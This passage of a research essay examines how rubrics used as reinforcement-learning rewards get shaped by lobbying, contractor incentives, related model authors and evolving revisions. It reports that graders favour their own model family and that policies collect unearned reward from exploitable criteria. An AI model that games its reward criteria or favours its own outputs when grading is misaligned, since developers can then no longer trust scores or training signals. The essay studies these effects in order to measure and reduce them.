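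Tuning therefore becomes influence when someone works to change a criterion for private benefit and someone else has the discretion to agree. The harm is the gap between the resulting rubric and the one the company would have chosen with the same information but no lobbying, plus the time people spent lobbying and resisting it. Readers can't identify this harm from a rubric's text or revision history, because the company might have made the same edit after learning something useful. Outsiders have the same difficulty when a board changes the weights in an executive's pay contract.

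An engineer whose promotion depends on a benchmark might abuse their own discretion, without lobbying anyone, by keeping whichever rubric raises the score. A company can deal with this by giving the decision to someone with no stake in the benchmark, but that remedy might not work against the product manager, who could lobby that person too.

People can also disagree about who the principal is. If a company has promised its customers a neutral model, the customers could reasonably see the company as their agent and a later change to the criteria as a broken promise. A government that makes neutrality a condition of purchase is exercising its authority as a buyer. Someone in the government then has to define neutrality, and companies that expect to gain or lose from the definition have a reason to lobby over it.

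### What hired experts gain from a criterion

Developers buy many of their criteria. In *You Could Be Next*, a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine based on conversations with more than 30 workers, Dzieza (2026) reports that AI companies collectively pay professionals billions of dollars to define good work in their fields. Mercor, a data company whose clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic, says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. On one of its projects, hundreds of people wrote prompts, an ideal response to each, and then a checklist of criteria defining that response. Each task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed it.

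Pay varies widely. Mercor's *Arts & Design Expert* listing, which promises applicants that their standards will "become the rubric that frontier AI is graded against", offers $60 to $80 an hour. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) reports rates of $100 or more for specialists, and Advisor Perspectives mentions $1,000 at the top of the market. The workers Dzieza describes usually knew the customer only as "the client", although Mercor's listing now says that project invitations will name the customer.

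Hourly pay gives an expert little financial stake in what the model says. A lawyer might award points for advice to consult a lawyer, out of conviction or loyalty to the profession, but would earn nothing extra for it. The working conditions create stronger incentives. According to Dzieza, software tracks the work to the second, and workers who miss their target times risk losing the job. One worker, a television producer, began switching the tracker off while reading instructions, and kept working unpaid when a task ran over. Nearly every worker reported that projects became more demanding while deadlines tightened and pay fell.

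An expert working to a deadline does best with criteria that are quick to write and that a reviewer will approve without discussion. Requiring the response to mention urgent imaging is one example. It may be more important that the response not frighten the patient needlessly, but a reviewer could easily send that criterion back as too subjective. Deadlines may therefore push experts toward criteria that reward including specific content, which already dominate many rubrics for other reasons.

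Some clients also want rubrics only for prompts that their model can't yet handle, so the workers have to find "stumpers", requests that the model will fail. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a similar requirement in its instructions for writing a rubric: as a rule of thumb, the model should fail about 50% of the items. The researchers gave these instructions to GPT-4.1, not to people. But several of them worked at the data company Scale AI, and according to the instructions the right number of items varies by "accounts and task types", so the wording may well have started as guidance for human contractors.

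The rule has a statistical justification. If the policy meets a criterion of weight $w$ with probability $p$, and does so independently of the other criteria, the criterion adds

$$w^2\,p\,(1-p)$$

to the variance of the points that responses earn. This is largest when $p$ is 1/2. In a GRPO group of 16 responses, a criterion that the policy meets 95% of the time gives every response the same verdict, and so has no effect, 44% of the time. At 50%, this happens about once in 33,000 groups.

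A target for the rubric as a whole does not guarantee that responses will earn different rewards. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, and the model always meets the same five and never meets the others. The rubric meets the target exactly, but every response earns the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the rubric.

Zhang and colleagues give a further reason for wanting demanding criteria. They rank responses from 0 to 1 by the reward that the developer uses. If $q(u)$ is the true quality of the responses at rank $u$, then under their assumptions the average true quality after training is

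$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. The factor $e^{u/\beta}$ makes mistakes about the best responses far more costly than mistakes about the rest. With $\beta$ at 0.2, a response at the top of the ranking counts about 12 times as much as one in the middle. A rubric that good and excellent responses both satisfy completely cannot tell them apart, so it fails where accuracy matters most.

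Their experiments support this reasoning. In medicine, a policy trained on GPT-4.1's initial rubrics won 21.7% of its comparisons against a stronger model. A policy trained on rubrics that GPT-4.1 had refined by comparing several excellent and varied responses won 34.4%. GPT-4.1 also judged these comparisons, but scores on HealthBench, which uses criteria written by physicians, rose as well, from 0.300 to 0.351. All of the rubrics started from instructions with the same rule of thumb, so the experiments support demanding criteria but do not test the 50% target.

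An author trying to meet that target can look for something important that the model gets wrong or ask for an obscure fact. Both count equally, and the obscure fact is usually easier to find. The rule also discourages criteria for what the model already does well. If a model recommends about 150 mEq in the bicarbonate case, the most important criterion in the rubric counts as an easy pass, and an author with too many passes might drop it. The reward would then do nothing to preserve the correct dose if answers with a different dose scored higher on the remaining criteria.

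Experts can also misjudge weights without any such pressure. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics from two benchmarks tended to put more weight on the less essential criteria. Five expert personas simulated by GPT-5.5 decided which criteria were essential, so some of the mistakes may be theirs. When the same researchers tested automated review by asking Claude Opus 4.8 to name the defect in a rubric, if there was one, it recognized sound rubrics as sound only 18% of the time, so a company that relied on this check would send most good rubrics back to their authors.

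### Contractors who use AI

Deadlines also tempt contractors to pass the work to a chatbot. Data companies forbid this because they sell verified human expertise. One retail expert Dzieza interviewed had to find requests that a model would fail, while the target time for each task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. The expert turned off the tracking software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to write a request that they could not answer. Then the expert asked another chatbot to check whether the result sounded like AI and, if so, make it sound more human.

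That last step resembles the button in the experiment by Corgnet and colleagues that let workers inflate their output on the manager's screen. The step doesn't improve the request and serves only to get the work past a reviewer. Attempts to catch such behavior are influence costs too. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reports obtaining a document for contractors who review other contractors' work on OpenAI projects. It forbids them to use AI themselves, even for grammar, and also bans AI detectors as unreliable. Reviewers instead look for repetitive words, telltale punctuation and suspiciously fast work. They must not tell colleagues why they are suspicious, because that would make AI use easier to hide. The secrecy also prevents contractors who did not use AI from learning what looked wrong.

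Two contractors told Cox that people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one contractor admitted using it and shared what appeared to be the termination letter. Mercor, which had hired two of the sources, replied that it immediately removes experts when it confirms such use. Neither Cox's evidence nor the retail expert's story shows how often contractors let a chatbot write criteria. Cox's report is mainly about people who rate and review responses, and the retail expert wanted help with a prompt. But rubric authors face similar deadlines, and a chatbot can easily write a checklist.

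Another contractor told Cox about deliberately choosing the worst responses to sabotage training, but doubted that it made much difference because hundreds of other people were also rating. A rater has some reason to doubt it, but if a rubric author deliberately wrote bad criteria, no other people's ratings would dilute the effect on that prompt. An author who secretly uses a chatbot may mean no harm, but the developer then gets a chatbot's criteria after paying for human expertise. The chatbot may also belong to the same model family as the model being trained.

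## Rubrics written by models related to the policy

Many developers now openly have a model write the rubrics. If that model shares weights or training data with the policy, or comes from the same model family, it may also share the policy's habits and blind spots. Its rubrics could then favor the policy without anyone lobbying for it.

### What a model is given and what it returns

Gunjal and colleagues had GPT-4o write their medical rubrics and o3-mini their science rubrics. Each model received a prompt and a reference answer and returned 7 to 20 weighted criteria. The researchers wanted the criteria to draw on expert knowledge, cover several aspects of quality, reflect differences in importance, and make sense to a grader who reads each one alone.

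The best policies trained on these rubrics scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than policies trained only on a grader's ratings from 1 to 10. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the advantage was up to 7%. The researchers also trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others. Physicians had already written criteria for all of these prompts, so the researchers could compare model-written rubrics directly with human-written ones.

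| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Grader's overall rating | 23.9% |
| Grader's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, with reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |

The reference answer made more difference than whether a model or a physician wrote the rubric. It probably helps because it contains things the model would otherwise have overlooked. Rubrics the model wrote without it were barely better than having the grader compare each response with the reference answer directly.

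None of this is evidence about rubrics written by models related to the policy, because in the main experiments the rubric author and the grader were both OpenAI models, while the policy was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. Other researchers use rubric authors more closely related to the policy, and in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) the policy itself takes over writing the rubrics as it improves.

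### How an author can favor the policy without intending to

A related author could ask for what both models already do and leave out what both overlook. Suppose a good answer has several equally important qualities. The policy achieves quality $i$ with probability $p_i$, and the author writes a criterion for it with probability $a_i$. If the criteria carry equal weight and the grader makes no mistakes, the policy's expected points, as a share of the expected points on offer, are

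$$\frac{\sum_i a_i\,p_i}{\sum_i a_i}=\bar p+\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a,p)}{\bar a}$$

where $\bar p$ is the policy's true average quality and $\bar a$ is the average chance that the author includes a quality. The covariance is positive when the author tends to think of the qualities that the policy achieves. For example, take ten qualities, of which the policy always achieves six and never achieves the other four. Its true quality is 0.6. If the author includes five of the six and only one of the four, the policy scores 5/6, or 0.83.

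A rubric author unrelated to the policy may also produce a positive covariance, because qualities that are easy to achieve are often easy to think of. Relatedness accounts only for any additional covariance that a related author produces.

A high score matters when a developer compares models or decides whether to release a policy. In the example it has no effect on GRPO training, because every response gets the same verdict on all six criteria. The harm to training comes from behavior that varies between responses. Suppose the policy ends half of its answers with a summary and admits uncertainty in a tenth of them. If the rubric's author includes a criterion that rewards summaries but none for admitting uncertainty, training will make summaries more common. It will do nothing to preserve the admissions of uncertainty, which may disappear if answers without them score better on other criteria.

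*Rubricon*, a method for generating rubrics, has a step that could make an author's own habits part of the standard. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, had GPT-5.1 write the criteria and also supply the example responses from a "strong" model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct supplied the "weak" ones. The method then calculates how much more often the strong responses meet each criterion:

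$$e(c)=\text{pass rate of strong responses}-\text{pass rate of weak responses}$$

It drops a criterion when $e(c)$ falls below −0.10. This makes sense if the strong model is better in every respect, since a criterion that the weaker model meets more often is probably misguided. But if GPT-5.1 is long-winded and the small Llama model is brief, it would drop a sound criterion for brevity. If both models share a fault, the criterion against it would have an $e(c)$ of about zero and survive, as long as the rubric author thought of it.

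To help catch omissions, Tkachenko and colleagues have a model write a response that meets every criterion in the draft rubric, then have a separate reviewer, who sees only the task and the response, look for what is missing. They also tested the finished rubrics on responses from eight OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. The resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.43 with rankings from expert-written rubrics, higher than any of the alternatives they tried but far from agreement. An average over all eight models cannot show whether GPT-5.1's criteria placed OpenAI's models too high.

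### Related graders

Much more research exists on graders from the same family as the model they grade than on rubric authors from that family. Evidence that graders favor related models is not evidence that rubric authors do, because a grader's favoritism affects whether a response is judged to meet a criterion, while an author's affects which criteria are in the rubric.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, removed the author's influence by using criteria that a computer program can check. One set came from instructions such as "no commas", and another consisted of 5,685 tests that programs written by the models had to pass. For a grader $J$ and a model $G$, let $\mathcal O(J,G)$ be the share of the criteria that $G$'s responses fail but that $J$ marks as met. The researchers measured self-preference as

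$$\frac{\mathcal O(J,J)}{\text{average of } \mathcal O(J,G) \text{ over models } G \text{ from other families}}$$

A generally lenient grader gets a ratio of about 1, because it makes as many allowances for others as for itself.

On the programming tests, 8 of 12 graders had ratios clearly above 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 1.78 and GPT-5's was 20, though GPT-5's ratio compares rare errors, since 97% of its verdicts were correct. The high ratios may come from misunderstanding rather than favoritism in the ordinary sense. A model that misunderstands a programming problem will write a faulty program, and it can miss the fault for the same reason when it grades the program. On the simpler instructions, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were statistically significant.

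Pombal and colleagues then tested graders on HealthBench, where no program can check the criteria, so they treated the majority vote of five models as the correct grade. Six graders were more lenient toward their own answers and four were stricter. Self-preference shifted model scores by up to 10 points, and GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4. The graders were more biased on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on those about accuracy. Grading by rubric reduced self-preference considerably compared with choosing the better of two responses, but did not clearly reduce it compared with giving each response a single score.

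A medical study relied more on the graders' own judgment. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions that practicing US physicians had submitted to the platform OpenEvidence. The questions came from an existing dataset. Each model then scored all eight answers from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, and ranked them without knowing which model had written each one. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models ranked it. When the researchers removed the five criteria and asked the models only to rank the answers to 100 of the questions, the difference was 1.26 positions.

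Ansari and colleagues conclude that rubric design is not an effective way to control self-preference. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because the judges could rank the answers in any order, whatever scores they had given. Under a rubric reward, the ranking is calculated from the verdicts. The result therefore applies best to graders that read a list of broad criteria and then use their own judgment, as in the variant that worked best for Gunjal and colleagues. In a second test with simulated consultations, though, self-preference also appeared in the rubric scores themselves once the researchers put them on a common scale.

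Telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced the effect only slightly, by 0.09 positions, so they were apparently responding to something in the text rather than to the model's name. Judges also ranked their own family's two answers 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did, but this average includes each model's ranking of its own answer, so it doesn't isolate a preference for related models. A physician review of the answers was still incomplete, so these figures show that models disagree about each other's answers but not which model is right.

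This favoritism may distort training less than it distorts comparisons between models. In a training run, one policy writes all the responses, so any bonus a related grader gives equally to all of them cancels out. The favoritism matters only when some responses are more typical of the model family than others, or when the grader overlooks a fault that only some responses have. This may be why Wang, Du and colleagues found that related reward models scored a policy's responses higher, but that training did not exploit those reward models any more than unrelated ones.

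### Preferences that pass through training data

A model can also resemble another because it was trained on the other's outputs. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when one model writes the training data and a related model judges the model trained on it. In their main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of a small "student" model on each set of answers, then had the models that wrote the answers judge the students against each other.

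Their score measures how far a student's win rate against another student rises above its average when the judge is related to its teacher. If the student wins 60% of comparisons under that judge and 40% under the other student's judge, its average is 50%. Its score is 20%, because 60% is a fifth more than 50%. The researchers average the two students' scores. The last column of the table converts each score into win rates for two students who would be equal on average.

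| Relation between data writer and judge | Score | Equivalent win rates |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% | 62% and 38% |
| Data writer trained on the judge's answers, different prompts | 22.3% | 61% and 39% |
| Data writer trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% | 60% and 40% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% | 54% and 46% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% | 51% and 49% |

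All of these figures come from students of GPT-4o and Gemini built on the small model Mistral-7B. The effect is not universal, since the score was about zero when GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 judged their own Mistral-7B students against each other.

The judges did not seem to recognize their students' responses. When asked to, they did about as well as guessing, while a simple classifier was 82% accurate at identifying which of three students had written a response. The students had learned their teachers' writing style, and the judges favored it. Rewriting the responses to remove that style lowered the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing their formatting had nearly the same effect.

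This study covers training data and judges but not rubrics. Its main figures probably overstate the effect a related rubric author could have, because the students learned by imitating whole answers, and a rubric gives a policy no text to imitate. When Li, Sun and colleagues instead had each teacher choose the better of two responses and trained the students on those choices, the score fell from 23.6% to 5.2%. A rubric author also affects the policy through judgments rather than examples, so 5.2% is the more relevant comparison, although choosing between two finished answers is a different task from writing criteria.

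The inheritance results matter to developers who consult one generation of models about the next. In that experiment, a model that had learned from the judge's answers wrote the data for a new student, and the preference reached the student almost undiminished.

Anthropic asked Claude models for feedback on drafts of its constitution, which guides the training of later Claude models. An earlier model had already learned a previous version of the company's principles, so it might find a draft's wording natural or overlook its omissions. Anthropic acknowledges a version of this problem in the constitution, writing that it does not treat Claude's endorsement of the document as strong evidence that the document is right, because training on it shapes the endorsement. Commenting gives a model less power than writing, since people at Anthropic decide which comments to accept. But a comment that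 changes a principle could affect many criteria, such as the 329 rubric items that another Claude model helped derive from the constitution.

### Relatedness or lack of skill

Model-written rubrics can also be poor simply because models are not yet very good at writing them. For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 pairs of responses and had people write criteria for each prompt without seeing the responses. Models then chose the better response in each pair using either their own criteria or the human ones.

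The seven models in the main comparison agreed with the human preference 46.7% to 60.4% of the time when they used their own criteria, and 73.4% to 85.3% of the time when they used the human criteria. The gap averaged about 26 points and was never less than 22. Writing more sets of criteria did not help, and GPT-4o-mini fell slightly, from 48.0% with 4 sets to 46.8% with 32. The best of the five rubric-writing methods covered only 54% of the human criteria, and under every method more than half of the model-written criteria matched none of the human criteria.

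One prompt reads, in full, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". It gives no interest rate, so the human rubric requires the response to say so and ask for one. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic instead, so a response that asks for the rate fails and one that assumes 3% and calculates a result passes. If the policy also tends to assume a rate, training on the model's rubric would reinforce that habit. On safety prompts, where a good answer often has to be a refusal, accuracy was about 25% to 39% with the models' own criteria and around 90% or higher with the human ones.

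The gap is probably smaller on ordinary prompts. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues selected pairs that mislead a superficial judge, for instance because the worse response is longer or better formatted. Several models did worse than chance on these pairs without a rubric. Gunjal and colleagues used unselected medical prompts and gave the model writing the rubrics a reference answer. Its rubrics trained a policy as well as physicians' rubrics did.

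*RubricBench* does not isolate the effect of relatedness, because it never compared how a model's rubrics performed on responses from related and unrelated models. Each model wrote and applied its own criteria, and the responses came from existing datasets. The gap was similar in size across OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba models, which suggests a weakness common to all of them. Dhole (2026), in *RubricRAG*, also found that the criteria a Qwen model wrote from a bare prompt matched human ones poorly. Showing the model human-written rubrics for similar questions improved its own. This is consistent with the model lacking information about what experts look for, though examples might also correct a bias.

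Researchers at Meta found a bias toward AI writing in general. In work published in September 2026, they removed a section from a computer-science paper and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. According to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), model judges preferred the replacement to the expert's original in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. When GPT-5.6 wrote a rubric for each task, the AI-written section scored higher every time. The rubrics tended to reward broad coverage and penalize experts for deliberate omissions.

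Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 each served as both writer and judge, and judges seem to have favored text from the other company's model too. Relatedness alone is therefore unlikely to explain a preference that never fell below 63.5%. The rubric result is even less informative about relatedness, because if AI-written sections win 100% of comparisons, a rubric written by a related model cannot raise their win rate any further.

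To fix this, Meta revised the instructions for writing rubrics until the experts' sections scored higher than the models'. On five papers set aside for testing, the experts' score minus the models' rose from −4.2 to +2.76 over seven rounds. This suggests that the earlier rubrics favored the models' sections more because the instructions were inadequate than because the model writing the rubrics had a fixed preference. But revising the instructions until the experts win may produce rubrics that reward superficial features of expert writing.

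The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-27B on the new rubrics, with a larger Qwen model as the grader. In blind comparisons of sections written for their own papers, they preferred the trained model's version 16 times and the untrained model's twice. On Wikipedia articles, the score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, on a scale where human writing scores 10. Meta acknowledges that the rubrics may still favor its own trained model.

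Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) provide another comparison in *Aligning Autoresearch*, which describes Meta's rubric method as one part of a larger project. They asked Meta's model Muse Spark to create a difficult benchmark for AI research, including the tasks, reference answers and grading criteria. Muse Spark also graded the results. Working without human direction, it produced a benchmark on which it scored 90 out of 100, the smaller Muse Glimmer scored 84, and an unrelated Nvidia model scored 80.

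The model that wrote the test could already pass it, apparently because the tasks were easy rather than because it asked for what it and its relatives do well. Claude Opus 5, another model unrelated to the author, scored 98. When humans supplied detailed instructions and sources for a benchmark about replies to peer reviewers, Muse Spark's score fell to 43.5 and Claude Opus 5's to 65.9. Only one run had no human direction, and it measured how hard the tasks were, not which responses the criteria favored.

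### An experiment that would separate the two

To separate relatedness from skill, researchers would need models from several families to each write rubrics for policies from every family. Apparently nobody has published such an experiment, although some have carried out parts of it. *RubricArmor* (2026) compares rubrics from several generators by training three policies on them, but all three policies are Qwen models. In *RUBAS* (2026), a study of AI agent safety, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and a Qwen model each wrote rubrics for 200 training examples, and the researchers applied all three sets of rubrics to the same responses. The three sets produced broadly similar scores, and a version that people had revised was generally stricter. This suggests that models from different families are lenient in similar ways, but similar average scores could hide differences on the responses that matter for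 a particular policy.

A full experiment could use three model families, each supplying one rubric author and one policy, with the policies similar in size. Each author would write static rubrics for the same prompts, with the same instructions and without seeing the policies' responses. Human experts would write a fourth set. A model from a fourth family would do all the grading, so the grader would be unrelated to any policy or author. Training each policy three times on each rubric set would take 36 runs.

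After training, independent experts would rate the responses without seeing any rubric. The quantity of interest is the unearned reward $E_{ap}$, which is how much more the reward rises than the experts' ratings do when policy $p$ trains on the rubrics of author $a$. The researchers would have to put both on a common scale, because one author's rubrics may spread scores more widely than another's. A simple model of the results is

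$$E_{ap}=\mu+\alpha_a+\pi_p+\rho\,F_{ap}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_a$ is how exploitable the author's rubrics are for any policy, $\pi_p$ is how much the policy exploits any author's rubrics, and $F_{ap}$ is 1 if the author and policy belong to the same family and 0 otherwise. The effect of relatedness is $\rho$. With two families, A and B, the researchers could estimate it as

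$$\rho=\tfrac12\big[(E_{AA}+E_{BB})-(E_{AB}+E_{BA})\big]$$

where the first letter stands for the author and the second for the policy. Suppose the unearned rewards were as follows:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Author A | 20 | 16 |
| Author B | 8 | 12 |

A developer who looked only at policy A would see 20 points of unearned reward with the related author and 8 with the unrelated one, and might attribute the whole 12-point difference to relatedness. By the formula, relatedness accounts for 4 of those points, and the other 8 arise because author A writes more exploitable rubrics for every policy.

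If $\rho$ were large, developers would have a good reason to take their rubrics from another company's model. If it were near zero but the authors differed in how exploitable their rubrics were, developers should choose the author with the least exploitable rubrics, even if it belonged to the policy's family. If $\rho$ were near zero and every model's rubrics produced more unearned reward than the human experts' did, another company's model would not replace human expertise. The results from *RubricBench*, *RUBAS* and Meta fit this third possibility best, although none of these studies measured unearned reward after training.

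$\rho$ can also be negative. Four of the graders on HealthBench graded their own answers more strictly than those of unrelated models, and a rubric-writing model that can identify the faults of its model family could write criteria that penalize them.

Repeating the experiment with graders from the policies' own families would show whether the problems caused by related authors and related graders make each other worse. For example, a related grader might overlook a fault even when an unrelated author has written a criterion against it.

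A result near zero would still need careful interpretation, because families measure relatedness imperfectly. Pombal and colleagues point out that most models are probably related to some degree, since developers train them on similar data or on each other's outputs. If a policy from one family had been trained on another family's answers, the experiment would count the pair as unrelated, and $\rho$ would be too small.

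## Rubrics revised in response to the policy's outputs

A model that writes a rubric can favor a policy it is related to, even if the rubric is static, meaning that nobody changes it after training begins. Many recent methods instead use an evolving rubric, which its author revises during training, usually after reading the policy's responses. The author can then fix bad criteria, but the policy's behavior can also affect the criteria that will score it.

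### Why developers revise rubrics

A static rubric often becomes less useful as the policy improves. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls a criterion saturated when every response the policy samples for a prompt earns full credit on it. Such a criterion has no effect on a GRPO update, so if the policy learns to meet seven of ten criteria every time, only the other three affect its training on that prompt. Once it always meets those too, training on the prompt stops, even if the answers are still mediocre.

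A saturated criterion still offers some protection, because if the policy begins to neglect it, some responses will fail it and the criterion will affect the reward again. An author who deletes the criterion loses this protection, although Tian and colleagues found that their policies kept meeting most of the earlier requirements after the criteria for them were deleted.

Authors also revise rubrics because they cannot foresee every fault. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to search the web and write long reports with citations. A policy can make its citations look more precise by copying retrieved text word for word, and a rubric author who has never seen a policy do this is unlikely to forbid it.

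Revising a rubric does not always keep the reward informative. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had one Qwen model alternate, on a fixed schedule, between training to answer prompts and training to write rubrics. They checked the model on 100 prompts every 200 steps. All the responses to a prompt earned the same reward for 27% to 32% of prompts through step 800, and for 44% at step 1,000. Better criteria help if equal rewards arise because the rubric misses real differences, but not if the policy has started giving nearly the same answer every time.

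### How a response can change the criteria

When developers revise a rubric in response to the policy's outputs, those outputs can influence the criteria and, through them, later rewards. A static rubric prevents this. Revision also recreates the commitment problem that Milgrom and Roberts described, because a developer who wants to learn from the policy's responses cannot also promise that those responses won't affect the criteria.

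A policy's outputs can change the rubric even when the model that writes the rubric is frozen. In *SERPO* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the rubric writer and the grader are frozen copies of the starting model, and only the policy learns. From each group of responses, the method saves one as good, one as normal and one as bad, according to their scores under the current rubric. The writer periodically reads the saved responses and proposes criteria that explain why the better ones are better. The policy then trains on the revised rubric, and the method saves examples from its new responses in the same way. With this loop, scores on HealthBench rose by up to 20.6 points over the starting model.

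The same method gradually removes criteria that fail to rank the good responses above the bad ones. Since an earlier version of the rubric determined which responses counted as good, an early mistake could persist. If the first rubric overvalues long answers, more long answers will count as good, and a later criterion that rewards brevity may be removed for contradicting that ranking. This is an inference from the selection rule, and the gains on HealthBench suggest that such mistakes did not dominate.

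In an earlier example, a response that led the author to change a rubric gained no reward from the change, because the old rubric had already scored it. Several of the new methods remove this delay by applying new criteria to the same responses that prompted them, before the policy is updated. Suppose one of eight responses ends with a table of key facts, and the rubric writer judges the table to be a strength and adds a criterion for it. Only that response gains a point, and the update makes such tables more common. The rubric writer has acted much like a rater, and training reinforces whatever it considers a strength. It still has one advantage over a rater, because a developer can read the criterion and delete it.

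### An outside model that compares responses

Online Rubrics Elicitation, a 2025 method by Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, uses a strong outside model to derive new criteria from comparisons between pairs of responses. *DR Tulu* compares all the responses to a question together. Before training, a language model uses web search results to write initial criteria for each question, and these apply throughout training. At every training step, GPT-4.1 reads the question, all the responses with their search results, and the existing criteria. It adds positive criteria for strengths or facts that the rubric does not yet cover, and negative ones for faults such as copying.

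GPT-4.1 earns no reward for its criteria, because only the policy is being trained. The safeguard against useless criteria is a filter that deletes any added criterion on which all the responses score the same, ranks the rest by how widely their scores vary, and keeps those at the top. The filter removes a trivial criterion that every response meets, but it ranks a trivial criterion near the top if only half the responses meet it.

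Training raised the policy's average score on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. The baseline is the same model before reinforcement learning, so the gain does not show how much revising the criteria contributed.

In *EvoRubric*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared rubrics revised this way with static ones. Their policy was Qwen3-8B, and each figure for a trained policy is the average of three training runs. LLMEval-Med is a Chinese medical benchmark.

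| Source of the criteria | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 34.2 | 49.3 |
| Static, written by Qwen3-8B | 38.9 | 53.0 |
| Revised by a separate, frozen Qwen3-8B | 39.5 | 51.7 |
| Revised by GPT-4.1 | 42.3 | 52.9 |
| Revised by the policy itself | 45.1 | 53.8 |

GPT-4.1's revisions added 3.4 points to the static result on HealthBench and nothing on LLMEval-Med. But Qwen3-8B wrote the static rubrics, so this comparison changes both the author's skill and the timing. When Qwen3-8B also revised the rubrics, the gain on HealthBench shrank to 0.6 points and the score on LLMEval-Med fell. Most of GPT-4.1's advantage therefore probably came from writing better criteria. Static rubrics that started from expert criteria reached 41.8 on HealthBench, nearly as high as GPT-4.1's evolving rubrics.

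Other researchers' tests of these methods have been less favorable. Tian and colleagues adapted *DR Tulu*'s method to writing video scripts, using GPT-5.4 to write both the static and the evolving rubrics. On twelve fixed measures of quality, the evolving rubrics averaged 70.4 out of 100 and the static ones 72.0. Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics*, tested Online Rubrics Elicitation on the hardest HealthBench cases. A policy with 8 billion parameters averaged 20.2 points per case with this method and 20.5 with fixed reference rubrics. The gap was much larger for a 4-billion-parameter policy, which averaged 5.9 with Online Rubrics Elicitation and 15.8 with the fixed rubrics. Both teams were promoting methods of their own, and Ding and colleagues ran each experiment only once.

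Tian and colleagues think that earlier methods discard criteria that are still useful. Their method replaces only saturated criteria and leaves the others and their scores unchanged. It keeps even criteria that every response fails, since the policy may not have learned to meet them yet. With GPT-5.4 again writing the replacements, the method raised the average score for video scripts from 72.0 to 75.8 when the new criteria targeted flaws seen in the responses, and to 74.0 when they described desirable qualities. GPT-5.4 also judged the final scripts, but people who compared them blind tended to agree with it. The advantage of targeting flaws fits the earlier evidence that many rubrics mostly reward added content.

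### A rubric writer that trains alongside the policy

*EvoRubrics*, from Peking University, is a different method from Alibaba's *EvoRubric*. In the Peking method, the policy and the rubric writer share a fixed base model, and each has its own small set of additional weights. The rubric writer receives only the prompt, but the policy's responses still influence its criteria because the writer's reward depends on how those criteria score the responses.

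For each prompt, the policy writes several answers and the writer produces several rubrics. The model DeepSeek-V3.2 grades every answer under every rubric, and the policy earns an answer's average score. The writer's reward has four equally weighted parts:

- discrimination, the standard deviation of the scores that the rubric gives to the answers
- diversity, how much the criteria differ from one another in meaning
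- alignment, how closely the rubric resembles an existing reference rubric
- constructiveness, how much the answers improve under the reference rubric after the policy revises them with the new one

Rewarding discrimination alone would encourage trivial criteria. Suppose two of four answers end with a summary and three give the right dose. A rubric that asks only for a summary gives scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest possible for scores between 0 and 1. A rubric that asks only for the right dose gives a standard deviation of 0.43, so the writer would get a higher reward by asking for the summary. Alignment and constructiveness counteract this by tying the reward to a rubric that the writer cannot change.

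On the hardest HealthBench cases, policies trained this way averaged 23.0 points with 8 billion parameters and 20.8 with 4 billion, compared with 20.5 and 15.8 under the fixed reference rubrics. DeepSeek-V3.2 graded both the training and the tests, so part of the gain may reflect that model's biases. Part of it also doesn't come from revision, since an untrained rubric writer, which could not adapt to the policy, still produced better results than the reference rubrics. Ding and colleagues suggest that a policy learns more easily from criteria written by its own base model.

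They also tried a version without the reference rubrics, in which the writer earned reward when revised answers scored higher under its own rubric. The criterion about summaries earns reward here too, since adding a summary to the two answers that lack one raises the average score from 0.5 to 1. The resulting 4-billion-parameter policy averaged 18.9 on the hard HealthBench cases, still above the 15.8 from fixed reference rubrics. On medical prompts from the dataset behind *Rubrics as Rewards*, however, it averaged 11.3, compared with 15.1 for the original model and 16.4 for the version with reference rubrics.

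### A policy that writes its own rubric

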